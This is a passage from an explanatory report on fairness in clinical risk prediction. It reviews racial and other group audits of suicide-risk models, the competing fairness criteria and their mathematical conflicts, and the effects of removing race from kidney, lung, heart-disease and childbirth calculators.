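In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that the network's attempt models performed less well at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, where the AUC was 0.67 in primary care and 0.65 in mental health clinics. This drop is larger than any difference between racial groups that Shortreed and colleagues found with their logistic regression for attempts.

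The researchers then trained new models on 755,322 local visits and compared their performance across racial groups. They calculated two parity ratios, one for how often the model flagged each group and one for its sensitivity in each group. A ratio of 1 means equality, and a common rule of thumb requires at least 0.8. The ratios by race were below 0.60 in almost every test, and in some tests sensitivity for Black patients was zero.

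The sensitivity ratios mean little, however, because the primary care test set contained only one Black patient with a suicide attempt. If that patient had one relevant visit, the model's sensitivity for Black patients could only be 0% or 100%. Overall sensitivity in primary care was 44%, so at least one racial group had a sensitivity of 44% or less. The ratio would therefore be zero if the model missed the Black patient and at most 0.44 if it identified them, so the model would fail the 0.8 rule either way.

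The mental health test set included twelve Black patients who attempted suicide. If a model identified six of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 21% to 79%. The ratios for flags are more reliable because the two test sets contained 3,698 and 6,105 visits by Black patients, but groups may be flagged at different rates partly because their risk differs.

The new models' AUCs should also be treated with caution because the researchers divided the data by visit, so the same patient could appear in both the training and the test data. As in the Navy study, a model could do well by matching test visits to patients in the training data, which may help explain AUCs as high as 0.98 in mental health clinics.

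Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning*, used Maryland data with many more suicide deaths, 1,944 in total, including 325 Black people. They compared the people who died by suicide with others who had died and with two groups of living patients, one from hospital records and one from insurance claims. For their best method, the difference in sensitivity between White patients and others ranged from 8.6 percentage points in one direction to 1.3 in the other. They counted any difference within 10 points as fair and concluded that the models were not biased by race.

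A 10-point allowance is generous, because a model that found 50% of suicides among White patients and 41% among everyone else would pass. In the claims data, race was missing for 69.4% of the living patients but only 0.3% of the people who died by suicide. The missing data barely affects sensitivity, which is calculated only from people who died, but it makes any comparison of false positive rates by race in the claims data unreliable.

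The models also had much higher sensitivity for people with a psychiatric diagnosis than for those without one, by up to 56 points depending on the method and data. If suicidal people in one racial group are less likely to have a diagnosis, a model will tend to miss more of them, even if it works equally well for diagnosed patients of every race.

### The outcome and the measure

Predicting suicide deaths can be harder than predicting a broader outcome, even with the same data and method. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* applied a simple statistical method to veterans' records and reported an AUC of 0.741 for a combined outcome that included less serious events, but 0.665 for suicide deaths alone. The study also warns against comparing AUCs between models that score visits and models that score patients, because people with frequent visits count many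 times in a visit-based model.

The choice of measure can even reverse which group seems worse off. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* followed the Vanderbilt model while it ran in the background of the hospital's record system. Among the patients with the highest scores, there was one suicide attempt for every 373 White patients and one for every 176 Black patients. A flag was therefore about twice as likely to be right for a Black patient, so by this measure the model performed better for Black patients. But if Black patients attempt suicide twice as often as White patients with similar scores, the model underestimates Black patients' risk. Some Black patients below the threshold might be at higher risk than White patients above it.

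Coley's audit shows that how well a model appears to work for a single group can depend heavily on the measure used. The model's AUC of 0.775 for Black patients would look acceptable in many papers, yet it missed about 90% of the visits it was meant to flag in that group.

### Religion and marital status

Few audits appear to compare groups by religion or marital status, and none of those described here does. Kitchen and colleagues had marital status in their data but compared groups by age, sex, race, psychiatric diagnosis, outpatient care and social needs.

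Enough married and unmarried people die by suicide to audit models by marital status. About 42% of the veterans who died by suicide in the data that Yin and colleagues used were married. If the proportion were similar in Maryland, an audit there would have about 800 deaths among married people and more among unmarried people, enough to measure sensitivity to within a few percentage points.

The closest evidence is that the veterans whose suicides REACH VET missed were more often married. This suggests that the model had lower sensitivity for married veterans, but the size of the difference is unknown without an audit.

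Checking whether a model works equally well across religions is harder, because medical records often omit religion and some religious groups are small. In the study by Kessler and colleagues, a religion with 2% of the 771 suicides would have about 15. If the model flagged eight of them as high risk, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in that group would be 27% to 79%.

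## What counts as a fair model, and can one model meet every criterion?

There is no agreed definition of a fair model. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a scoping review, found 63 fairness measures in 42 studies, and only 19 of the measures were designed for health care. Some of the main criteria also conflict. If suicide is more common in one group than in another, no realistic model can have the same sensitivity, false positive rate and positive predictive value in both. A hospital therefore has to choose which criteria to prioritize, and the choice depends largely on what happens to the patients the model flags.

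In the formulas below, the vertical bar means "given", so P(flag | suicide, group 1) is the probability that the model flags a member of group 1 who will die by suicide.

### Ignoring the group

The simplest criterion is blindness, which any group-blind model meets. If x is the patient's record without the sensitive variable, then

score = f(x)

and two patients with the same x get the same score, whatever their race. Blindness is easy to check, and nobody has to defend giving points for being White. But a blind model can't allow for records that mean different things in different groups, and proxies can still do much of the work of race.

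Counterfactual fairness is stricter. A patient's score must be the same as it would have been if the patient had belonged to another group:

P(S₁ = s | x, group 1) = P(S₂ = s | x, group 1)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the scores that one patient, a member of group 1 with record x, would get as a member of each group. To find S₂, researchers must change the race field and everything else in the record that would have differed with the patient's race, which might include neighbourhood and diagnoses. The criterion therefore covers proxies for race as well. To apply it, researchers need a causal model of how race affects the rest of the record, and they cannot tell from patient records alone whether that model is right.

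Counterfactual fairness can also prevent a model from reflecting real differences in risk. If divorce raises a man's risk of suicide, a counterfactually fair model would still have to give him the score he would have had if he had stayed married. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019) proposes a weaker version that avoids this problem. It requires equal scores only if the patient's outcome would also have been the same in both groups.

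### Equal flags and equal errors

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

P(flag | group 1) = P(flag | group 2)

Demographic parity means flagging the same share of patients in each group. The four-fifths rule, from US employment guidelines, is a looser version that requires the lower share to be at least 80% of the higher one. Label bias can't distort demographic parity, because it doesn't depend on recorded outcomes. Pfohl and colleagues consider demographic parity appropriate if every patient would want a flag, whether or not they go on to have the outcome.

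The objection to the four-fifths rule is that groups may differ in need. Suppose that 40 of every 100,000 people in group 1 die by suicide and 10 of every 100,000 in group 2. A perfect model would flag exactly those people, so the share flagged in group 2 would be 25% of the share flagged in group 1, and the model would fail the rule.

Equalized odds allows for differences in need by comparing people who have the same outcome. It requires equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates:

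P(flag | suicide, group 1) = P(flag | suicide, group 2)

P(flag | no suicide, group 1) = P(flag | no suicide, group 2)

Equal sensitivity on its own is called equal opportunity. According to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, these are the criteria researchers use most often in clinical prediction. A perfect model meets both. But a hospital can equalise sensitivity by missing more suicides in the group the model serves best, which helps nobody. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that equality requirements tend to level down in this way.

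Suicide is rare, so if a model flags 5% of a group, its false positive rate in that group is also almost exactly 5%. Requiring equal false positive rates is therefore nearly the same as requiring demographic parity, and the objection about need applies to both.

### Flags and scores that mean the same thing

Equal PPV requires flagged patients to have the same risk in every group:

P(suicide | flag, group 1) = P(suicide | flag, group 2)

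If a model has the same positive predictive value (PPV) in every group, clinicians can take every flag equally seriously. However, this criterion does not account for the people the model did not flag. A model could flag 40% of the people who die by suicide in one group and 4% in another and still have equal PPVs.

Calibration within groups applies to every score, not just to those above the threshold:

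P(suicide | score = s, group 1) = P(suicide | score = s, group 2) = s

If a score of 1% means a risk of 2% in one group and 0.5% in another, clinicians have a reason to treat patients with the same score differently because of their group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives this as the main argument for calibration. But only nine of about 270 fairness studies had assessed calibration, according to *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024).

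A calibrated model can still have unequal PPVs. Suppose flagged patients have scores of either 0.2% or 1%, and both scores are accurate in both groups. If half of the flagged patients in group 1 have the higher score, the PPV in that group is 0.6%. If a tenth of the flagged patients in group 2 have the higher score, the PPV is 0.28%.

Calibration is also a weak requirement on its own. A model that gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.04% and everyone in group 2 a score of 0.01% can be perfectly calibrated in both, even though it uses only group membership. If the hospital flagged the highest scores, it would flag only members of group 1. Calibration can conflict with blindness too. If race predicts suicide even among patients with the same x, a model that uses only x will overestimate risk in one group and underestimate it in the other.

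### Weighing benefits against harms

Net benefit counts how many people a model correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for each false positive. The size of the penalty depends on the threshold t, the risk at which flagging a patient does as much good as harm. At that risk,

t × benefit of a true positive = (1 − t) × harm of a false positive

so a false positive does t/(1 − t) as much harm as a true positive does good. For a group of N people,

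net benefit = [true positives − t/(1 − t) × false positives] / N

A model with a sensitivity of 40% and a false positive rate of 5% in both group 1, which has 40 suicides per 100,000 people, and group 2, which has 10, meets equalized odds. If t is 0.1%, finding one person who would die justifies up to 999 false positives. In group 1, the model has 16 true positives and 4,998 false positives per 100,000 people, so its net benefit is 16 − 4,998/999 ≈ 11. In group 2, it has four true positives and about 5,000 false positives, so its net benefit is 4 − 5,000/999 ≈ −1, which means it does more harm than good.

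It would be a mistake to require equal net benefit, however. Flagging nobody gives a net benefit of zero in both groups, which is perfectly equal, but leaves group 1 with four times as many deaths. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore add the group's starting position:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

where p is the base rate and λ is how much the treatment helps, from 0 if it is useless to 1 if it fully prevents the harm. They suggest choosing the model that most improves the position of the worst-off group, and not equalising the groups at any cost.

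They tested the measure on 477,558 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, with models that predicted type 2 diabetes. With no intervention, the subgroup net benefit was 9,801 per 10,000 for White participants and 9,380 for Asian participants. A model that included ethnicity raised these figures to 9,808 and 9,435, which narrowed the gap by 48. Without ethnicity, the model underestimated Asian participants' risk, and their figure was 32 lower than with it. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, but by making both groups worse off.

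The choice is harder when capacity is limited. In a second test, on lung cancer screening, only 3% of people could have a scan. The result for the most deprived fifth of the population varied by 4.2 per 10,000 depending on how the researchers set the thresholds, while the result for the whole population varied by 0.8. A health system could therefore do noticeably more for the most deprived people while losing little overall benefit.

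For suicide, the intervention's effect, λ, may be zero. The evaluation of REACH VET detected no effect on deaths, and if λ is zero, changing the model or threshold does not change the subgroup net benefit.

The value of a true positive may also differ between groups. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which treating a sick person adds 60 points of quality of life in one group and 45 in another. The model had a higher overall net benefit than treating everybody (0.469 against 0.467), but treating everybody gave a very slightly better average quality of life. Net benefit counts a true positive as one unit in both groups, even though treatment helps one group more. The adjusted measure has a similar weakness. If a suicide flag led to good outpatient care in one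 group and mostly to detention in another, adding up the true positives would hide the difference.

### No group worse off for being asked

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, start from what patients might expect when they disclose their race or religion. Their criterion, which they call fair use, has two conditions for every group g:

error for g with the variable ≤ error for g without the variable

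error for g when its members report g ≤ error for g when they report any other group

If the first condition fails, the group would get better predictions from a model that leaves out group membership, and if the second fails, its members would get better predictions by misreporting their group. Patients usually report their own religion and marital status, so a model that breaks either condition gives some of them a reason to withhold that information.

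A variable can improve predictions overall but make them worse for one group. In one of the paper's invented examples, a disease affects all 25 young men and all 25 older women, but none of the 24 young women or 27 older men. A model without age or sex predicts that nobody is ill and makes 50 errors. A model with one term for age and one for sex makes only 24 errors, but all of them are young women wrongly predicted to be ill. To identify the young men and older women who are ill, the model has to raise the score both for being young and for being female, and young women get both increases. Adding an interaction between age and sex would fix this.

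The researchers then tested models on six real clinical datasets. With logistic regression and a simple term for each characteristic, at least one group had a significantly higher error rate on four of them. In a separate model of deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, adding race and sex lowered the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men. The test data included only about 400 patients, divided into six groups, so the figures for small groups are rough. As a remedy, Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving each group the predictions of whichever model works best for it.

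Fair use is hard to test in suicide models because small groups have so few suicides. A test would also have to use calibration or net benefit rather than the overall error rate, because a model that flags nobody is right about more than 99.9% of people.

### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that the PPV was the same for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be correct, and that the equal PPV made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable.

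The proof takes only a few steps. If a group has N members and a base rate of p, then

true positives = sensitivity × p × N

By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive:

false positives = sensitivity × p × N × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the number of people without the outcome, (1 − p) × N, gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × sensitivity

where FPR is the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only way out is a false positive rate of zero.

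The table applies the formula to the groups with 40 and 10 suicides per 100,000. In each case, two measures are equal across the groups and the third is not.

| Equal in both groups | Group | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | 1 | 40% | 5% | 0.32% |
| | 2 | 40% | 5% | 0.08% |
| Sensitivity and PPV | 1 | 40% | 5% | 0.32% |
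| | 2 | 40% | 1.25% | 0.32% |
| False positive rate and PPV | 1 | 10% | 5% | 0.08% |
| | 2 | 40% | 5% | 0.08% |

For sensitivity and PPV to be equal across the groups, the model would have to be far more accurate in group 2, where a flag would have to multiply the odds of suicide by 32 instead of 8. A hospital cannot achieve that by moving the threshold. If scores follow bell curves, raising the threshold in group 2 until the PPV reached 0.32% would cut sensitivity there from 40% to about 8%, so the model would flag about one, rather than four, of the ten people in that group who will die.

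Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They considered calibration within groups together with two conditions that resemble equalized odds: people who have the outcome must get the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not. Call these averages u and v. In a calibrated model, the scores in each group add up to the number of people with the outcome, so

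p × u + (1 − p) × v = p

which rearranges to

v = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − u)

If the groups have different base rates, the same u and v can satisfy this equation in both groups only if u = 1 and v = 0, meaning the model predicts perfectly. For example, if people who will die average a score of 1% in both groups, survivors must average about 0.04% in group 1 and 0.01% in group 2.

### What the theorems leave open

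Both results follow from arithmetic, so they apply whatever method produces the scores. Removing race from the model doesn't avoid the conflict, and neither does replacing the model with clinicians, whose judgments also have error rates and PPVs.

The theorems don't justify every difference that an audit finds. The conflict between criteria doesn't explain a low AUC in one group, such as the one for American Indian and Alaska Native patients in the 2021 audit, because the AUC does not depend on the base rate. The theorems also don't prove that meeting some of the criteria is pointless. A better model makes fewer errors in every group, which makes the criteria matter less.

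It may also be enough to meet the criteria approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a model can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. They compare base rates by subtraction, so suicide rates of 0.04% in group 1 and 0.01% in group 2 count as nearly equal, because they differ by only 0.03 percentage points. But the first rate is four times the second, and in practice the ratio can matter more. With equal error rates, one in every 313 flagged patients in group 1 would die by suicide, compared with one in every 1,251 in group 2.

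For COMPAS, the base rates were 51% and 39%, so the conflict was less severe. Chouldechova found that letting the PPVs differ by a few percentage points allowed a wide range of error rates, and suggested that unequal PPVs may sometimes be the best of the three compromises.

All of this assumes that the recorded base rates are correct. Suppose that officials recognise only half of the suicides in group 2, so the true number is 20, and that the model flags the unrecognised suicides as often as the recognised ones. The true PPV in group 2 is then 0.16%, and the gap in PPV between the groups is twofold rather than fourfold. If the true number were 40, the model would meet all the criteria, but an audit based on recorded deaths would still show a fourfold gap. Misrecorded deaths can also make an unfair model look fair. Undetermined deaths explain little of the gap in suicide rates between Black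 and White Americans, so some conflict between the criteria would remain after correcting them.

### Training a model to meet a criterion

Developers can build a fairness criterion into the fitting procedure. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tried this with 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute. The data came from Stanford's hospitals, a US insurance database and intensive care units in Boston. The sensitive attributes were race and ethnicity, sex, and age. The models predicted death, a long stay or readmission, but none predicted suicide.

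For each combination, the researchers trained neural networks to minimise

prediction error + λ × unfairness

where λ (unrelated to the λ in net benefit) sets how heavily unfairness counts. For demographic parity, unfairness was the difference between each group's scores and everyone's scores. For equal opportunity, they compared only patients who had the outcome, and for equalized odds they compared patients with and without it separately. They measured the differences in two ways, which made six penalties, and tried ten values of λ for each.

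Without a fairness penalty, the Stanford readmission model had an AUC of 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.78 for Asian patients, but it was well calibrated in all groups. The penalties for equalized odds and equal opportunity lowered accuracy for every group, with few exceptions, and generally made calibration worse. The demographic parity penalty often reduced accuracy, but in the readmission model it raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. In one case, a penalty for unequal opportunity between men and women increased that inequality.

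Pfohl and colleagues note that a different way of enforcing the criteria might have reduced accuracy less. They also warn that meeting a criterion can give a model a "veneer of neutrality" if nobody examines what its predictions lead to. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 review, describes a 2022 follow-up that concluded that fairness penalties typically bring no greater net benefit and recommended training the model normally, then adjusting its thresholds.

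Pfohl and colleagues had already tried in 2019 to train models for their version of counterfactual fairness, using the records of 129,633 adults admitted to Stanford's hospitals. One neural network simulated the record and outcome each patient might have had with a different race. Another predicted the outcomes, and its training penalized it whenever a patient and the simulated counterpart had the same outcome but different scores.

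Without the penalty, changing a Black patient's race to any other lowered the predicted probability of a long stay, on average, even when the simulated outcome was the same. A modest penalty greatly reduced these differences. For long stays, the AUC fell only from 0.851 in an ordinary model to about 0.844. For deaths in hospital, it fell from 0.893 to 0.800, and over a third of that loss occurred before the researchers applied any penalty. No one can verify the simulated patients, so a model that is fair to them could still be unfair to real ones.

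### Flags that help and flags that coerce

Recent work ties the choice of fairness criterion to the decision the model informs. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, say the choice depends on the intended clinical use, and they focus on calibration. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests an auditing method on simulated patients, chooses the criterion according to which error does more harm. It prioritizes equal rates of missed cases for readmission, where a missed patient goes home without support, and calibration within groups for deaths in intensive care.

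By the same reasoning, equal sensitivity matters most if a suicide flag leads to a phone call or a safety plan, because a patient the model misses may get no help. If the number of calls is limited, equal PPV or calibration also matters, because a call to a low-risk patient in one group could have gone to a high-risk patient in another. Pfohl and colleagues recommend these criteria where clinicians have limited capacity or too many alerts.

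A fixed number of flags also makes it important how patients rank against members of other groups, which the AUC within each group doesn't measure. Pfohl and colleagues used a cross-group version in their 2020 study:

cross-group AUC = P(score of a person with the outcome in group 1 > score of a person without it in the other groups)

This could have revealed the problem in the 2021 audit, where the model ranked Black patients reasonably well against one another but placed few of them above the threshold used for all patients. For models that predict when an event will happen, *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) proposes a related ranking measure intended for decisions about who gets scarce preventive care.

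If a flag can lead to compulsory admission, false positives matter more. Chouldechova analysed a policy that gives people labelled high-risk a harsher sentence, and the same calculation works for detention. If a share c of flagged patients are detained, then among people who would not have died,

difference in detention rates = c × (FPR₁ − FPR₂)

Suppose that c is 2% and the model has the same sensitivity and PPV in both groups, but its false positive rate is 5% in group 1 and 1.25% in group 2. For every 100,000 people in each group who would have survived anyway, the hospital would detain 100 in group 1 and 25 in group 2. Equal false positive rates would remove this difference, but flags in group 2 would then be right only a quarter as often as flags in group 1, so clinicians would be detaining people in group 2 on much weaker evidence.

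Coercion also undermines criteria that treat accuracy as a benefit to the patient. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that their fair use conditions apply only if people want accurate predictions. A patient who fears detention may prefer a low score even if it is wrong, and may have good reason to hide a divorce from a model that would use it to predict risk more accurately.

A suicide flag can lead to either help or detention, and clinicians may respond to it differently across groups. If the false positive rate is 5% in both groups but clinicians detain 2% of flagged patients in group 1 and 4% in group 2, there would be 100 needless detentions per 100,000 people in group 1 and 200 in group 2. An audit of the flags alone would not detect this difference, so the hospital would also have to compare what happened to patients after the flag.

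## Who gains and who loses when race is taken out?

Removing race from a medical formula raises some patients' results and lowers others'. Whether a patient gains depends on which way race had moved the result and on what doctors use the result for. Psychiatry has little evidence on this, but other branches of medicine have more. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reports in its brief *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

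### An invented outreach programme

Suppose a health system has two groups of 100,000 patients with identical clinical records. Within a year, 40 people in group 1 and 10 in group 2 will die by suicide. The system can offer outreach to 100,000 patients, half of the total.

A group-aware model scores everyone in group 1 above everyone in group 2, so every place goes to group 1. This reaches all 40 people in group 1 who will die but none of the 10 in group 2. A group-blind model gives every patient the same score, so in effect the places go to a random half of each group. Removing the group variable therefore takes places from 20 people in group 1 who will die and gives places to five in group 2 who will die, which reduces the total reached from 40 to 25.

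The comparison changes if officials missed some suicides in group 2, which is a form of label bias. The group-aware model still assigns every place to group 1 because it learned from the recorded deaths.

| True suicides in group 2 | Reached by the group-aware model | Reached by the group-blind model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (all recorded) | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 15 |
| 20 (half recorded) | 40 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 10 |
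| 40 (a quarter recorded) | 40 of 80 | 40 of 80 | 0 |

In all three rows, the official records would show the group-aware model reaching 40 of 50.

These are numbers of people reached, not lives saved. If outreach prevented one in ten of the deaths it could have, a difference of 15 people reached would mean a difference of one or two lives.

The example also exaggerates how much group membership matters, because real patients have different records. Suppose that 5,000 people in each group have attempted suicide before and that they account for half of the deaths in their group. With 10,000 places, both models pick these people and reach 25 of those who will die. With only 5,000 places, the group-aware model picks the people in group 1 with an earlier attempt and reaches 20, while the group-blind model splits the places between the groups and reaches 12 or 13. The group variable matters only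 if the places run out among patients who can't be told apart by their clinical records.

### Adjusting a measurement or predicting an event

Some medical formulas have used race to adjust a measurement, such as an estimate of how well a patient's kidneys work now. Others have used it to predict an event, such as a heart attack in the next ten years. Suicide models also predict an event, so evidence from kidney and lung tests applies to them only in part.

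| Tool | What it estimates | What the race term did to Black patients' results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney function equation | a present quantity that doctors can measure directly | made their kidneys look healthier |
| Lung function equation | whether a measured breath is normal | made their lungs look healthier |
| Older heart risk calculator | a future heart attack or stroke | raised their predicted risk |
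| Older calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean | the success of a future labour | lowered their predicted chance |
| First version of REACH VET | a future suicide | lowered their predicted risk compared with White patients |

### Kidney function

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the amount of blood the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly is complex and expensive, so they usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. An estimate below 60 indicates chronic kidney disease. At 20 or below, a patient on the transplant list starts to build up waiting time, which gives them priority.

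In 1999, researchers added a race adjustment to the kidney function equation based on studies with few Black participants and a false theory about creatinine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). The 2009 version of the equation raised a Black patient's estimate by about 16%. If a White patient's estimate was 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level would get about 21, and only the White patient would qualify for transplant waiting time.

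In 2021, researchers refitted the equation without race. *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* (Walther, Winkelmayer and Navaneethan, 2022) applied both versions to national survey data. The new equation moved about 1.0 million adults, all Black, to a more severe stage of kidney disease and 4.5 million, all non-Black, to a less severe stage.

Deleting the race term from a kidney function equation changes only Black patients' estimates. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculated that deletion would raise the share of Black adults with kidney disease from 5.8% to 10.4%. Refitting the equation without race changes everyone's estimates, because it produces one formula that fits the whole population as well as possible. Walther and colleagues found that refitting raised the share from 7.1% to 9.9% among Black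 adults and lowered it from 7.5% to 5.9% among others. The starting points differ because the two studies used different survey years.

*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies, with 44,721 participants, that checked these equations against direct measurements. Creatinine equations with a race term tended to overestimate Black participants' kidney function, but the results varied widely. The largest underestimate, 12.3 units, came from applying the 2009 equation without its race coefficient to 37 Black people who had offered to donate a kidney. Underestimating kidney function could get a sick patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it could also lead a hospital to turn down a healthy donor.

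The 2021 equation still slightly underestimates kidney function in Black people and overestimates it in others, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* uses this to argue for the 2009 equation. With that equation, an estimate of 75 corresponded to nearly the same measured function in Black and non-Black patients, but with the 2021 equation it does not. Here, leaving race out conflicts with calibration within each racial group.

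Kidney medicine can avoid this conflict by measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood, which gives estimates of kidney function that hardly depend on race. Suicide prediction has no equivalent. Yan and colleagues found that equations based on cystatin C alone had average errors of 0.5 units or less in both groups. *New race-free creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations* reports that equations that include cystatin C also predict cardiovascular death better than those that use only creatinine.

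### Giving back time on the transplant list

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US transplant list, banned race-based estimates of kidney function in July 2022. In January 2023, it told hospitals to correct past harm. According to a presentation from SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients, a hospital looks for an old test where a Black patient's estimate was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or below without it. It then backdates the patient's waiting time to that test. Some Black patients have sued over the delays.

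HealthDay reports that a study of 181,314 transplant candidates, led by Rohan Khazanchi, found that 21,119 had received waiting-time credit by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, and 7,484 of them received a kidney during the study, although some would have received one anyway. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings after the change and then levelled off. It rose both for patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and for those who joined afterwards, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*. OPTN's two-year review (2024) found that Black candidates had a better chance of getting onto the list and qualifying for waiting time.

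The rate for other candidates did not change significantly. L. Ebony Boulware of Wake Forest University, who wrote a commentary on the study, said this suggests the policy did not harm them. That may be right, since the total number of transplants was rising. But with a fixed supply of kidneys, the gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates, who made up 31.1% of the list, would have lowered the rate for the others by about 2.4 per 1,000. A drop that small could easily go unnoticed while supply was growing.

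Many Black patients received no credit. According to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, 32% of Black candidates' listings received credit in the first year. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 104 of one hospital's 274 eligible patients lacked the necessary laboratory records. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some patients may not have been diagnosed until their kidneys failed, and that some hospitals had more resources than others to search old records. The credit therefore tends to miss patients who had the least medical care.

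### Lung function

A lung function test measures how much air a patient can breathe out, both in total and in the first second. The laboratory compares the result with those of healthy people of the same age, sex and height, and calls it abnormal if it is in the lowest 5% of that range. Older equations for calculating the range also used race and set a lower normal range for Black patients, so the same result could count as normal for a Black patient and abnormal for a White one.

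No direct measurement can settle which normal range for lung function is right, because the dispute is about which healthy people to compare a patient with. If poverty or pollution has reduced lung function among Black people, using a lower range for them means classifying that damage as normal. The best available test is whether the people whose classification changes when race is removed turn out to be ill. The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations in 2023.

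Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, applied both the race-specific and race-neutral equations to old tests from a Boston hospital. Switching to the race-neutral equations moved 19.2% of 988 Black patients from normal to abnormal on at least one measure, and 15.0% of 22,297 White patients from abnormal to normal. The researchers then examined how fast the volume of air each patient could breathe out in the first second had declined.

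| Patients | Normal under both equations | Changed category | Abnormal under both equations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 1.59% a year | 2.06% a year | 1.89% a year |
| White | 1.97% a year | 1.82% a year | 2.45% a year |

Black patients whose results the race-neutral equations reclassified as abnormal declined about as fast as those whose results were abnormal under both sets of equations. White patients reclassified as normal resembled other White patients with normal results. This supports the race-neutral equations, but the differences were not statistically significant, and only 110 Black patients changed category on this measure. There was no such pattern for total volume.

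Other researchers have found similar changes in diagnosis. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the number of Black patients with signs of restriction (lungs that hold too little air) rose by nearly 40%. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found that, at a safety-net hospital, the new equations gave White and Hispanic patients normal results more often and Black patients normal results less often.

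An abnormal result may lead to earlier treatment, but it can also make the same person lose a job. Managed Healthcare Executive reports a national projection in which the new equations, which omit race, disqualify 754,000 more Black people from firefighting, while 1.27 million more White people and 181,000 more Hispanic people qualify. In the same projection, annual disability payments rise by $1.1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $524 million for White veterans.

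### Heart disease and childbirth

Removing race from heart disease models lowers Black patients' risk scores. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* explains that the calculator US doctors long used to decide who should take statins estimated a higher risk of heart attack and stroke for Black patients than for other patients with equivalent risk factors. This raised the concern that Black patients might get too many prescriptions.

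In 2023, the American Heart Association released PREVENT, a set of equations that predicts cardiovascular risk without using race. *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (2024) estimated that PREVENT would move about half of US adults to a lower risk category and almost nobody to a higher one. At the treatment thresholds then in use, 14.3 million fewer people would take statins or qualify for them. The drop in people getting statins and blood pressure drugs would lead to a projected 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes over ten years. The changes in eligibility would affect a larger share of Black adults than of White adults.

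Removing race accounts for only part of the projected loss of treatment under PREVENT. The model also uses newer data and different predictors, and it lowers the predicted risk of most White patients too. A health system could offset the loss by lowering the treatment threshold. The projection therefore shows what can happen if doctors replace a model and keep the old threshold, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing race alone.

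The vaginal birth after caesarean calculator estimates how likely a woman's attempt at vaginal birth is to succeed. The old version asked whether she was African American and whether she was Hispanic, and a yes to either could greatly lower the estimate. Its developers replaced it in 2021 with a version that asks neither question, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Researchers remove race from childbirth calculator in effort to advance equity* (2021).

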